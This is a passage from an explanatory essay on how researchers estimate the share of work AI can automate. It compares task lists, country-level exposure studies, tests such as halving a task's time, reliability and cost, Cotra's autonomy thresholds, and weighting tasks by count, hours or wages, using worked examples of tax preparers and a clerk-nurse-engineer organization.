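Cai and colleagues split up O*NET's tasks but ended up with fewer atomic activities than O*NET has tasks, because they also merged duplicates across occupations. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga split tasks without merging them across occupations, and got a longer list than O*NET's. The same database can therefore give a denominator of about 16,000 or about 24,000, depending on whether storing supplies in a hospital and in a restaurant counts as one activity or two. Cai and colleagues say that their atomic activities could be split further, and that people could divide the same work in many other ways.

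The ontology is meant to help predict where AI will be useful. If AI can write, it can probably write reports and emails, and a researcher can assume so until evidence shows otherwise. Cai and colleagues placed 13,275 AI applications and 20.8 million robots in the ontology and found that the top 1.6% of activities accounted for more than 60% of AI's market value. This shows how concentrated AI products are, but it is weaker evidence about what AI could do, because developers may not have tried the other activities. The categories also depend heavily on what verbs mean. "Dress" includes dressing children, patients, shop mannequins and cadavers, and a robot that could dress a mannequin might still be far from able to dress a child.

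Epoch AI wrote a new list of tasks for AI research. Its researchers wanted to track how close AI is to automating that work, and found O*NET's 15 statements for research scientists too broad to be useful. They drew on earlier literature and their own brainstorming to write more than 60 tasks in six categories. One group of tasks, for example, covers monitoring training runs, catching problems and getting the runs back to a healthy state. The researchers then rated how far current AI automates each task.

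| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up, with no change in how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks of the task, under close direction |
| 4 | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result |
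| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. The researchers split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and they went into more detail on tasks that require research "taste", since people disagree about those. This makes the list more informative about which parts of research AI can't yet do. But it also gives tasks requiring taste more entries than they would have on a coarser list, so the automated share will look lower if AI is bad at them. The list might also miss progress altogether, because AI systems could do research in ways that look nothing like a human team's, perhaps without ever needing to write a memo summarizing their findings.

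### One list, 124 economies

Even a better list would not give one answer for the whole world. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model classify 18,797 O*NET tasks in each of 124 economies. A task counts as exposed in a country if existing technology could credibly take over a non-trivial share of the labor it requires there. The technology can be any kind of automation, including ordinary software and industrial robots, and exposure includes cases where it helps workers rather than replacing them.

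The exposed share ranges from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. The list of tasks is the same for every country, so the difference comes entirely from judgments about local conditions. In the model's explanations, automation was more feasible where firms had machinery, digital records and connected systems, and less feasible where work depended on local knowledge and trusted relationships. For instance, software can check invoices cheaply if they arrive as files, but not if suppliers write them by hand and settle disputes in person.

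Most earlier studies gave a task the same score in every country. Garg and colleagues measured the effect of this by applying the US answers everywhere. When the model considered local conditions, 43.2% of judgments in low-income countries changed from exposed to unexposed, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. The ranking of occupations changed too. Its typical correlation with the US ranking was 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income ones, so a researcher can't correct the US scores just by scaling them down.

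A language model might have a mistaken picture of work in South Sudan, and other models could share the mistake. Garg and colleagues therefore checked the scores against data on what firms use. Country-specific scores predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed scores did in 11 of 12 countries, and they improved predictions of AI use in 19 of 23 countries in European data. Across countries, however, the scores for individual tasks were only very weakly associated with how much people used Claude for those tasks, at about 0.02 on a standardized scale. The association was stronger for broad groups of activities, at 0.19, so the general pattern is more believable than any single score.

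The 3.3% is the share of tasks on an American list that are exposed under South Sudanese conditions. It counts every task equally, including tasks that hardly anyone in South Sudan does, so it does not measure the share of the country's work that machines could do. Not all of the exposure is due to AI, which plays a material part in roughly 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. If South Sudan is typical of the poorest countries, AI is important for only about 1% of the tasks on the list there.

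### Lists that leave out physical work

Many milestones cover only cognitive or computer-based work, so they leave out many physical tasks that machines can already do. In the *Global Automation Atlas*, physical work accounts for about a quarter of exposed tasks in high-income countries and about 5% in low-income ones. Cai and colleagues found that physical activities made up 12% of the market value of AI, including robots, while information activities made up 72%.

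A list of computer-based work leaves out more than a list of cognitive work, as the plumber example showed. The same activity can also belong on the computer-based list in one occupation but not in another. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga point out that a pottery instructor demonstrates techniques to students by handling clay, while a math teacher does so by solving problems on a whiteboard.

The result also depends on whether the analyst removes whole occupations, whole tasks or separate activities. A list of jobs that people can do from home excludes heating technicians. If the analyst keeps the occupation but removes every task with a physical part, the list loses the technicians' task "diagnose and repair". If the analyst splits that task, only the diagnosis stays on the list. AI could then do 100% of the listed part of the task while a technician still had to visit every broken heating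 system to repair it.

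## When a task counts as automated

A rater with a list of tasks still has to decide which ones count as automated. Researchers and forecasters use at least seven tests, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to pass, with preparing a tax return as the example task.

| Test | What it would mean for tax returns |
|---|---|
| AI speeds the task up | A preparer who uses AI finishes a return in half the time |
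| AI sometimes does it acceptably | AI completes some returns correctly, but someone has to find out which |
| AI does it reliably without a person | AI asks the client for missing facts and completes the return, and nobody needs to check it |
| AI does it more cheaply | The AI costs less than the preparers, including the cost of building and maintaining it |
| A firm could adopt it within a year | A tax firm could reorganize its work around the AI in that time if it made this a priority |
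| Enough computing power exists | The available chips could run enough copies to prepare every return that people prepare now |
| Firms have switched | Tax firms use the AI and no longer pay people to prepare returns |

The order is only approximate, since a firm can switch to AI that isn't reliable. But the choice of test greatly affects the estimate. In 2023, researchers using a speed-up test found that AI could affect about half of all US tasks. Davidson's 2023 figure of less than 1% of cognitive tasks used a much stricter test.

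### Halving the time

The best-known speed-up test comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which calls a task exposed if a large language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a worker needs without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if the person receiving the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped.

Raters imagined a worker of average expertise using OpenAI's most powerful model. They were to assume that the model could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless it was included in the input. They then put each O*NET task or activity in one of four categories.

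| Category | Rule | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model would not halve the time, or the task needs a lot of human interaction | Repairing equipment after an inspection |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone would halve the time | Translating a text |
| E2, exposure with added software | The model alone would not halve the time, but software built on it could | Summarizing documents of more than 2,000 words |
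| E3, exposure with image tools | The model and a system that handles images would save significant time together | Reading text from PDFs |

Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for their analysis and calculated three shares. The narrowest, α, counts only E1. The broadest, ζ, counts E1 and E2 equally. The middle one, β, gives E2 half credit, because someone still has to invest in the software. Based on human ratings, α was 15% of tasks, β 31% and ζ 47%. Based on GPT-4's ratings, which used a similar rubric, the shares were 14%, 35% and 56%.

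The main result, which uses β, was that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed was only 3% with α and up to 49% with ζ. Most of the exposure therefore depended on software that nobody had yet built.

The close match between the human raters and GPT-4 on α is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. They agreed on 81% of tasks, but two raters picking 15% and 14% of tasks at random would agree on 75%. The published figures imply that GPT-4 selected only about a third of the tasks that people had put in E1. The matching totals are also not independent evidence, because Eloundou and colleagues had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to the human ones. Agreement on ζ was considerably better.

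### Exposure is not replacement

The human raters gave tax preparers a ζ score of 100%, which means that for every task on the preparers' list, someone could develop software that at least halves the time it takes. A preparer who used to spend two hours on a return might spend one, but a person would still work on every return, so the score is not a forecast that the job will disappear.

Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure doesn't distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. For example, they rated prescribing medication for allergies as E2, but explained that a person would still have to make the final decision. A faster prescriber is like Acemoglu and colleagues' worker with a better drill.

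The share of working time saved is smaller than the share of tasks exposed to AI. If all tasks took equally long and AI exactly halved the time for 47% of them, it would save 23.5% of working hours but might still do none of the tasks alone.

A review by Epoch AI separates full automation of a task from partial automation, which makes the worker more productive, and from deskilling, which lowers the skill the task requires. Many published ratings combine the three. Deskilling is particularly easy to miss. If AI can apply the tax rules, a firm could hire people with no tax training to collect clients' documents and enter the figures. The firm might pay them less but employ as many people for as many hours as before, so the share of work counted as automated would not change if it were based on time saved.

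### Reliability and the cost of checking

The claim that AI can prepare a tax return could mean only that it has done so once. In *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), leading models correctly calculated less than a third of a set of simplified US federal returns, even with all the necessary information. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab*, which tested 2026 models, is closer to a preparer's job because the model has to notice missing facts and ask a simulated taxpayer for them. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right in 64% of returns. Another model, Fable 5.1, got the final outcome right in 82%. The two benchmarks are too different to show how fast AI improved, but the *TaxLab* scores show that the success rate depends on whether a correct final result is enough to count as success.

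An AI with a high success rate may still be unreliable. Rivet's *TaxBench*, which draws on one company's work for real clients, reports both how often an AI succeeds on a single attempt and how often it succeeds on all five of five attempts. If an AI succeeds 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

Until AI is reliable, someone has to check its work. Suppose a person needs h hours to prepare a return and c hours to check the AI's draft. The draft is correct with probability p, and the person starts again if it isn't. The average time per return is then:

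time = c + (1 − p) × h

If a tax preparer takes two hours to prepare a return and one hour to check an AI's draft, and has to start over on the 36% of drafts that are wrong, each return takes 1.72 hours on average. The AI is right almost two thirds of the time but saves only 14% of the preparer's time. If checking took 1.28 hours, the AI would save no time. This example is pessimistic, since a preparer would usually correct a bad draft instead of discarding it. But even with perfect drafts, the preparer would spend an hour per return until someone decided that checking was unnecessary. Eloundou and colleagues make a similar point about lawyers, for whom a model's usefulness depends on whether they can trust it without going back to the original documents.

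OpenAI's definition of AGI requires reliability of this kind, since it refers to "highly autonomous systems". People still disagree about whether AI has met the definition. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes that Dean Ball claimed Claude Opus 4.5 at least met OpenAI's definition, and that she was among those who objected. Grace and colleagues' survey question about tasks combined reliability with cost.

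### Cheaper than a person

AI can do a task well and still cost more than the person who does it now. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often this happens with computer vision, software that interprets images. It begins with the example of a small bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients haven't gone bad. The bakers are each paid $48,000 a year, so the checking costs about $14,000 a year. A camera and a trained model could do it, but under the study's assumptions the engineering alone would cost nearly $3 million over five years.

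Svanberg and colleagues searched O*NET by hand and identified 420 tasks that depend on vision, such as examining trays to make sure that they contain the right items. They surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate a system would need to be. From the answers they estimated the cost of building, training, maintaining and running such a system for five years, and compared it with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task. A task counted as worth automating if the system was cheaper:

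share worth automating = pay for vision tasks where AI is cheaper / pay for all vision tasks

Tasks worth automating accounted for 23% of the pay for vision tasks. Vision tasks accounted for only 1.6% of US pay outside farming, so those worth automating made up about 0.4% of that total. Of jobs, 36% included at least one vision task, and 8% included at least one worth automating.

Most of the cost of an automated system is the same however many workers it replaces, so whether automation is profitable depends heavily on scale. Svanberg and colleagues found that even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. They also recalculated the share under more favorable assumptions.

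| Assumption | Share of vision pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much as the worker | 30% |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team does the engineering | 49% |
| A single system does each task for the whole economy | 88% |

The 23% estimate is now dated and was always uncertain. The engineering costs came from one case study of a different kind of AI project, and about 40% of the tasks needed more accuracy than the cost data covered. Svanberg and colleagues also expected most firms to need specially trained models. If a general-purpose model can do a firm's task, the firm can skip much of that training work, which puts it closer to the 49% scenario.

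Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary of the research, predicts a first wave of automation where it is already profitable, then a slower phase that depends on lower costs or new business models.

Svanberg and colleagues treated automation as all or nothing. A follow-up by Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let firms choose how accurate a system to buy. The last few points of accuracy are disproportionately expensive, so a firm may do best with AI that handles part of a task while people do the rest. With each firm acting alone, work accounting for 10.8% of pay for vision tasks was worth automating, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. The fall from 23% doesn't mean that AI became more expensive, because Li and colleagues used a new cost model and counted only the part of a task that AI takes over.

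When firms in the same industry share systems, the amount of vision work worth automating varies by occupation. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on vision tasks, and Li and colleagues found it worthwhile to fully automate nearly all of that work, since screeners sort what they see into a few categories. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on vision tasks, but these involve more than 250 categories. AI would take over less than half of that work and would not fully automate either of the two tasks.

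Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only when systems are not widely shared. If one system served the whole economy, 99.6% of pay for vision tasks would be worth automating, and almost all of that would be full automation. This is still under 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual. It can therefore be worth automating about a tenth of the work or nearly all of it with the same technology, depending on how many firms share the cost. Tax preparation is probably nearer the upper end, since federal tax rules are the same for every American firm.

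### "Readily perform" and "readily automate"

In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can "readily perform" a task if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organizations could complete them within a year if they made it a priority. An AI that could prepare tax returns only after a firm had spent three years reorganizing its records would fail this test. If the firm could profitably switch in six months, the AI would pass even if the firm chose not to switch.

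Davidson largely sets aside the cost of running the AI, because he expects it to be low by the time AI can do the task. He estimates that renting enough chips to match a human brain costs about $10 an hour, assuming that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common estimate, and that a chip that does a tenth of that rents for $1 an hour. The comparison with a brain is speculative, and he acknowledges that heavy demand could raise chip prices or that the first capable systems could be very expensive. But running costs may not be the main obstacle. On Svanberg and colleagues' assumptions, the bakery would spend at most $240 a year running its system, but millions engineering it. Davidson's requirement that adoption be profitable covers the engineering cost.

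"Readily automate" also requires enough computing power for AI to replace everyone doing the task. An AI that could do half of all cognitive tasks would replace hardly anyone if the world's chips could run only one copy. In Davidson's example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. The computing power needed can rise as automation proceeds. If people who no longer write emails take up programming, AI will have more programmers to replace.

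Davidson avoids the problem of partial automation by treating each task as the smallest possible subtask, which AI either can or can't do. This is simple in a model but hard to apply to a real list of tasks, because even the activities that Cai and colleagues call "atomic" can be split. Nobody can directly observe what a firm could do within a year either, so estimating the share of tasks that AI can readily perform always requires some judgment.

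### When firms switch, and when they can't

It is easier to observe whether firms have switched. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog post from Second Thoughts, suggests using the displacement of workers in a particular job as a milestone. But displacement often lags behind what AI can do, because regulation and ordinary friction slow firms. Some firms will also deploy AI before it is ready. And jobs tend to shift towards whatever AI can't yet do, so a firm might employ as many "tax preparers" as ever, even though they now give advice instead of preparing returns.

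Sometimes a rule or a preference keeps people in a task that AI could do. Suppose the law required a licensed person to read and sign every tax return. AI could do all the calculations reliably and cheaply, and the firm would still need people. If the analyst treats the signature as a separate task, AI has automated the preparation and only a small legal task remains, but if the signature is part of preparing a return, AI hasn't automated the task. Davidson's definition mentions engineering and workflows but not the law, and he discusses regulation as a reason why AI's economic effects might lag behind its abilities. So under his definition, a legally protected task could presumably count as one that AI can readily perform.

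Eloundou and colleagues noticed that both people and GPT-4 had difficulty rating tasks where a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgment or empathy. Both also had trouble rating meetings and negotiations, where AI helps only if several people change their habits. Customers may also want a person to provide the service. According to Epoch AI's summary, the occupations that AI researchers expected machines to master last included nurses, therapists and politicians. If patients want a human therapist, software that gives the same advice isn't providing the same service, so whether AI can do therapy depends on how the rater defines the service. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rate legal and professional restrictions separately, which at least lets readers see how much of a result depends on them.

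### Taking the people away

Cotra suggests a test that doesn't need a list of tasks. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines removing all the people from a sector and asks how much its output would fall. She defines three thresholds:

- Adequacy is the point at which machines can produce something without people, however little.
- Parity is the point at which removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would.
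- Supremacy is the point at which removing the people would increase output.

Suppose a tax office's staff and AI together complete 1,000 returns a week, and the staff would complete 400 without the AI. If the office would complete none without its staff, the AI is not adequate. The AI reaches adequacy once it can complete any returns alone, parity once it can complete more than 400, and supremacy once it can complete more than 1,000. Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, where a person paired with a computer adds delay and expense without improving the play.

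Farming shows that these thresholds are a poor measure of what machines contribute. Cotra estimates that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants, which means machines multiply output more than tenfold. Yet if nobody could do any farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. By this test, modern farming is no more autonomous than farming was in the year 1000. The two losses add up to much more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

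Removing people also removes the work that task lists leave out, so an AI that had mastered every task O*NET lists for an occupation could still fail the test. A looser version of the test allows some loss. Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%. She calls this threshold fairly arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity. She also warns that changing the definition can double or triple the forecast time for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

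Nobody is likely to run the experiment, because no company would hand its research over to AI systems that could only just keep it going. AI systems could therefore become adequate without anyone noticing. In 2026 Cotra thought that AI agents left alone to do AI research would probably get stuck within weeks, but she wouldn't have been shocked to learn that they were already adequate. Whether agents are adequate also depends on how long they are given. Cotra says that agents that achieve nothing in a month might make a little progress over several years.

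## Weighting tasks by number, hours or wages

Once raters have decided which tasks AI can do, the tasks have to be weighted to produce a single percentage. In the accounts office, changing only the weights moved that percentage from 25% to 60%. Most published shares weight tasks by number, hours or wages, or by a mixture of these.

Count weighting gives every task on the list the same weight:

count share = number of tasks AI can do / number of tasks on the list

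Hours weighting gives each task the total time that everyone spends on it:

hours share = hours people spend on tasks AI can do / all hours people work

Wage weighting uses pay instead of time. Davidson chose it for his forecasts, and in his *Takeoff speeds report* the weight of a task T is:

weight of T = pay that everyone earns while doing T / all the pay that everyone earns

A person's pay for a task is the time they spend on it multiplied by their hourly wage. The wage share is the share of total pay earned on tasks AI can do.

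### Clerks, nurses and engineers

Suppose an organization employs 60 clerks at $20 an hour, 30 nurses at $40 and 10 engineers at $80, and everyone works the same number of hours. Its task list has 4 tasks for clerks, 10 for nurses and 6 for engineers. AI can do 3 of the clerks' tasks, which take up 80% of their time. It can do 1 of the nurses' tasks, which takes up 5% of their time, and 2 of the engineers' tasks, which take up 20%. The table applies these figures to one hour of work by all 100 people.

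| Occupation | Tasks AI can do | Hours on those tasks | Pay for those hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 3 of 4 | 48 of 60 | $960 of $1,200 |
| Nurses | 1 of 10 | 1.5 of 30 | $60 of $1,200 |
| Engineers | 2 of 6 | 2 of 10 | $160 of $800 |
| Total | 6 of 20 | 51.5 of 100 | $1,180 of $3,200 |
| Share | 30% | 51.5% | 36.9% |

The hours share is the highest because most of the staff are clerks and AI can do most of their work. The wage share is lower because clerks are paid the least. The count share is the lowest, mainly because half the listed tasks belong to nurses, who are less than a third of the workforce.

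Now suppose someone rewrites the list and splits each of the clerks' three automated tasks in two, so that "check invoices" becomes "check paper invoices" and "check electronic invoices". AI can now do 9 of 23 tasks, and the count share rises from 30% to 39%, even though neither the work nor the AI has changed. The hours and wage shares stay the same, because each pair of new tasks takes the same time as the old one.

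Many published figures weight tasks equally, or nearly so, within each occupation and then weight occupations by the number of workers. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones and then counted the workers in exposed occupations. With equal weights within occupations, this method gives 51.3% for the invented organization, which is close to the hours share only by coincidence. Splitting the clerks' tasks raises the figure to 58%. Weighting occupations by employment therefore doesn't fix the problem if the weights within occupations still depend on how someone wrote the task list.

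### Estimating how people spend their time

Weighting tasks by hours or wages requires data on how people divide their time between tasks. Davidson accepts that nobody could measure his weights precisely, since this would mean examining every worker's tasks, time and pay and making many arbitrary judgments. He thinks rough conclusions are still possible, and suggests that a skeptic can treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale for AI progress.

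Since O*NET has no data on how long tasks take, several researchers have used its importance ratings as the weight. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out that barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilizing their instruments as important, though they probably spend far more time cutting hair. A professor may spend much of the week on email without thinking it important.

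Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, used frequency instead. The two MIT researchers started with O*NET's survey answers for 12,495 tasks and converted each answer into a number of times a year. "Yearly or less" became 1, "daily" became 260 and "hourly or more" became 2,080, while workers who never do the task counted as 0. They averaged the results for each task and divided by the total for the occupation:

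time share of a task = times a year people do the task / times a year they do any of their tasks

Farm labor contractors, for instance, do their seven tasks about 1,960 times a year in total. Supervising the workers they have hired accounts for about 471 of these, so it counts as 24% of their time. Directing and transporting workers to the fields accounts for about 116, or 6%.

The calculation assumes that every task in an occupation takes equally long each time someone does it. If getting workers to the fields takes four times as long as each of the other tasks, its share is 20%, not 6%. Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by making non-routine tasks longer than routine ones. The original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new shares when non-routine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they took five times as long.

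Bouquet and Sheffi argue that a task's frequency matters more than its length, because the frequencies they use range from 1 to 2,080, while the longest task is unlikely to take more than ten times as long as the shortest. Ten times seems much too low. An accountant might spend two working weeks on a company's annual accounts and three minutes on a phone call, a ratio of 1,600 to 1. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to work that people do rarely but for a long time.

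Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to estimate the missing task lengths. When they asked a language model for them directly, the answers added up to more hours than people work. They then asked the model the easier question of which of two tasks takes longer each time someone does it, for every pair of tasks in an occupation, and turned the answers into a ranking. Finally, they used an optimization program to search for lengths that fitted the ranking and, combined with O*NET's frequencies, filled a seven-hour working day.

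Weighting tasks by hours or wages can give a very different result from counting them. The table shows this for three occupations, using an exposure test like the one Eloundou and colleagues introduced.

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed to AI | Share of time exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

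A language model can help massage therapists with treatment plans, records and referrals, but these take up little of their day. Actuaries have many tasks dealing with people, such as negotiating terms and testifying to public agencies, but spend most of their time on a few analytical ones. Switching to time weights replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that dropped out were clerical or customer service jobs, and the new ones included economists and statisticians.

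These estimates also have weaknesses, since nobody timed the tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did have 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations rank their own tasks by length. The rankings agreed moderately well with the estimates, about as well as individual workers agreed with their group, which is decent evidence for the order of the tasks. The program also favored solutions with a large gap between the longest and shortest tasks, although a different rule barely changed the conclusions. The 89% for actuaries is therefore uncertain, though the direction of the change is credible.

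If the estimates are even roughly right, frequency is a poor substitute for time, because people often do their most frequent tasks quickly. Task rankings by frequency and by estimated time were significantly correlated in only 131 of 876 occupations, and in those the correlation tended to be negative.

Better time data would matter a lot for milestones because a few tasks take up much of the working day. When Bouquet and Sheffi applied their time shares to US census data, the largest 1% of tasks (85 tasks) took up 18% of all labor, and the largest 10% took up 61%. An AI that could do 10% of tasks by count could therefore do up to 61% of the work by hours.

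### Why an hourly wage is not the price of a task

In the invented organization, the wage share is lower than the hours share because AI mostly does low-paid work. For language models in the US, wage weighting seems to have the opposite effect. Bouquet and Sheffi combined their time shares with GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues' study. Tasks that people could do in half the time with software built on a language model made up 42% of labor but 51% of pay. Unexposed tasks made up 43% of labor but only 34% of pay, since many of them are manual and relatively low-paid.

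Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, found the same pattern with newer ratings. They had seven language models rate O*NET's tasks again and used the MIT time shares to calculate an exposure score from 0 to 1 for each occupation. On the 2023 ratings, the average score was 0.50 for the best-paid fifth of US workers and 0.18 for the worst-paid fifth. On the lowest of the new indices, the averages were 0.42 and 0.09, so the gap hardly changed.

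All wage-weighted figures of this kind depend on the assumption that every hour of a person's work is worth the same. Employers pay for a whole job, and nobody observes a separate price for each task. Bouquet and Sheffi therefore describe their division of pay in proportion to time as an imputation, not an estimate of what each task earns. An employer may pay an engineer $80 an hour for the ability to do the hardest part of the job, even if the engineer spends most of the day on things that many people could do.

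In the example of the clerks, nurses and engineers, the standard method values the engineers' two automated tasks at $160, which is 20% of their combined pay of $800 an hour. If these tasks are form-filling that a clerk could do for $20 an hour, they are worth $40, and the wage share for the organization falls from 36.9% to 33.1%. If they are instead the hard part of the job and a clerk could do everything else, the rest of the job is worth $160 and the two tasks are worth $640, which raises the wage share to 51.9%. The way these tasks are priced can therefore change the result by almost 19 percentage points, even though they take up only 2% of the organization's hours.

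A task doesn't always have a single right price, because the value of automating it can depend on what other work is waiting. If AI does an hour of an engineer's form-filling and there is plenty of design work to do, the employer gains an hour of design, which may well be worth $80 or more. If there is no more design work, the employer gains no more than it would by giving the forms to a clerk.

### The Iceberg Index

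*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) weights skills, rather than tasks, by wages. It describes 923 US occupations using more than 32,000 skills, and catalogs more than 13,000 AI tools, such as coding assistants and software that automates office workflows. A language model matched each tool to the skills it could perform, based on the tool's description, and people reviewed the matches. By this measure, AI could perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion.

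Chopra and colleagues contrast this with a "Surface Index" of 2.2%, or about $211 billion, which they describe as visible AI adoption. The index measures the same kind of skill overlap, but only for computing and technology occupations, where people use AI most. It does not measure the share of work that AI already does. The other figure is five times as large because it covers a much wider range of office and professional work, so the gap does not show that employers are using a fifth of what AI can do.

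An overlap means that a tool exists for something people in an occupation are paid to do. Like exposure, it does not predict job losses. For example, Chopra and colleagues expect financial analysts to remain even if AI can do much of their document processing and routine analysis. They count a skill if AI has demonstrated it in at least one context, and assume that it transfers to others. A program that summarizes technical documents for a software company would thus count toward similar skills in a hospital, where a mistake could be much more serious. They acknowledge that this assumption may make the index too high, though their exclusion of robots and tools not yet in production may have the opposite effect.

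Two checks against real data support parts of the method. About 85% of common career moves were between occupations with very similar skills, so the skill lists seem to describe jobs reasonably well. With states divided into three groups, the Surface Index also matched data on Claude use for 69% of states, compared with about a third expected by chance. Neither check tests the 11.7% figure.

Chopra and colleagues also estimate that AI can perform about 16% of labor tasks. The gap between 16% and 11.7% is weak evidence about who is exposed, because the paper doesn't show that the two percentages differ only in whether tasks are weighted by wages. If they did, the gap would mean that AI can do mostly low-paid work, which would contradict the pattern that Bouquet and Sheffi found.

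### Which weight for which purpose

Weighting tasks by what they cost is the right way to estimate how much a small improvement in AI would add to output. A well-run firm moves money between tasks until the last dollar it spends on each brings in the same amount. If it spends ten times as much on one task as on another, getting 1% more of the first is then worth ten times as much as getting 1% more of the second. The general version of this result is Hulten's theorem. The most precise definition in the *Takeoff speeds report* likewise weights each task by the percentage by which output would rise if the economy did 1% more of it. Davidson expects these weights to match pay if the economy allocates its resources efficiently.

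The costs must include machines and buildings as well as pay. Suppose pay is half of the invented organization's costs, and AI makes the tasks it can do 10% more productive. Output rises by about 36.9% × 50% × 10%, or 1.8%. Using the hours share by mistake would give 2.6%. The method works only for small changes, because large ones would alter what each task is worth.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates the share of tasks that machines have taken over in several US industries since the middle of the 20th century. Jones and Tonetti note in a footnote that their model calls for an equally weighted average. Some tasks matter more than others in the model, but its figures for how productive people and machines are at each task already account for this, so weighting the average by importance would count it twice.

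The remark is about counting the tasks that have moved to machines, not measuring how much the move adds to output. Jones and Tonetti calculate the contribution to productivity growth by multiplying the extra speed at which machines improve by capital's share of costs. They use cost shares again to estimate the gain from making AI extremely productive at a group of tasks. Their work therefore supports weighting tasks by cost when measuring output, and weighting them equally for one quantity in the model.

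Even for that quantity, weighting tasks equally is safer in the model than on a real list. The model takes its tasks as given, but Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT write a list for each industry and judge which tasks machines did in each decade. A different list could have split some tasks and merged others, as in the example of the clerks. Their results depend heavily on the count of automated tasks. In their main estimate for US private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. When they halved the rate at which tasks became automated, this minimum fell to 0.1 points.

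Hours are a better weight than wages for measuring displacement, because a clerk's lost job should count as much as an engineer's. In the example, AI can do as much work as 51.5 people do now. That many people will not necessarily lose their jobs, but the wage share of 36.9% would understate how much of the staff's working time AI could take over. The wage share would be more useful to a government that wanted to know how much taxable pay was at risk. Either figure should come with a breakdown by occupation, because clerks account for 48 of the 51.5.

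Wages are also the natural weight for estimating AI's market value. The organization pays $1,180 an hour for work that AI can do, and would have little reason to pay an AI company more for the same work. The company would probably earn much less, because competitors with similar systems would push the price down. It could earn more than $1,180 an hour only if the AI did better work or the organization wanted more of it at the lower price. The wage bill is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating the size of the market, but a poor forecast of AI companies' sales.

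Wage weights face a serious objection when a milestone covers the whole world. Davidson acknowledges that badly paid tasks count for less, and people in poor countries earn far less than people in rich ones, often for similar work. Suppose one billion people earn $20 an hour, three billion earn $2, and everyone works the same hours. If AI can do all of the first group's work but none of the second's, the wage share is 77%, although three quarters of the world's workers are unaffected. The share is only 23% if AI can instead do all the work of the lower-paid three billion and nothing else.

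Weighting tasks by wages counts a teacher in a rich country for more than one in a poor country, even though both may teach the same number of children and the difference in pay partly reflects what families and governments can afford. This weighting suits a forecast of world output at market prices, where the rich country's teacher does count for more. The share of hours is a better measure of how much of humanity's work AI can do.

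## The choice of baseline year

In 1800, about three quarters of American workers farmed. Machines now do most of what those workers did, so most work is already automated if measured by the task list and weights of 1800. Yet nobody considers the combine harvester AGI, even though it outperforms people at what was once the most common kind of work. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", which excludes a harvester with a driver, but few people would call a driverless harvester AGI either.

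The same could happen with AI. Togelius (2024) argues in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* that once machines outperform people at some valuable work, that work becomes less valuable and people find other things to do. Someone from a thousand years ago would be amazed that hardly anyone farms today and that many people are management consultants or rheumatologists.

Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, borrows the conservation term "shifting baselines" to explain why people don't notice past automation. Someone who starts fishing today thinks a small catch is normal because they never saw the larger catches of the past. Likewise, hardly anyone misses the laundresses, meter readers and telephone operators whose work machines took over.

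### Farming by the weights of 1800 and of today

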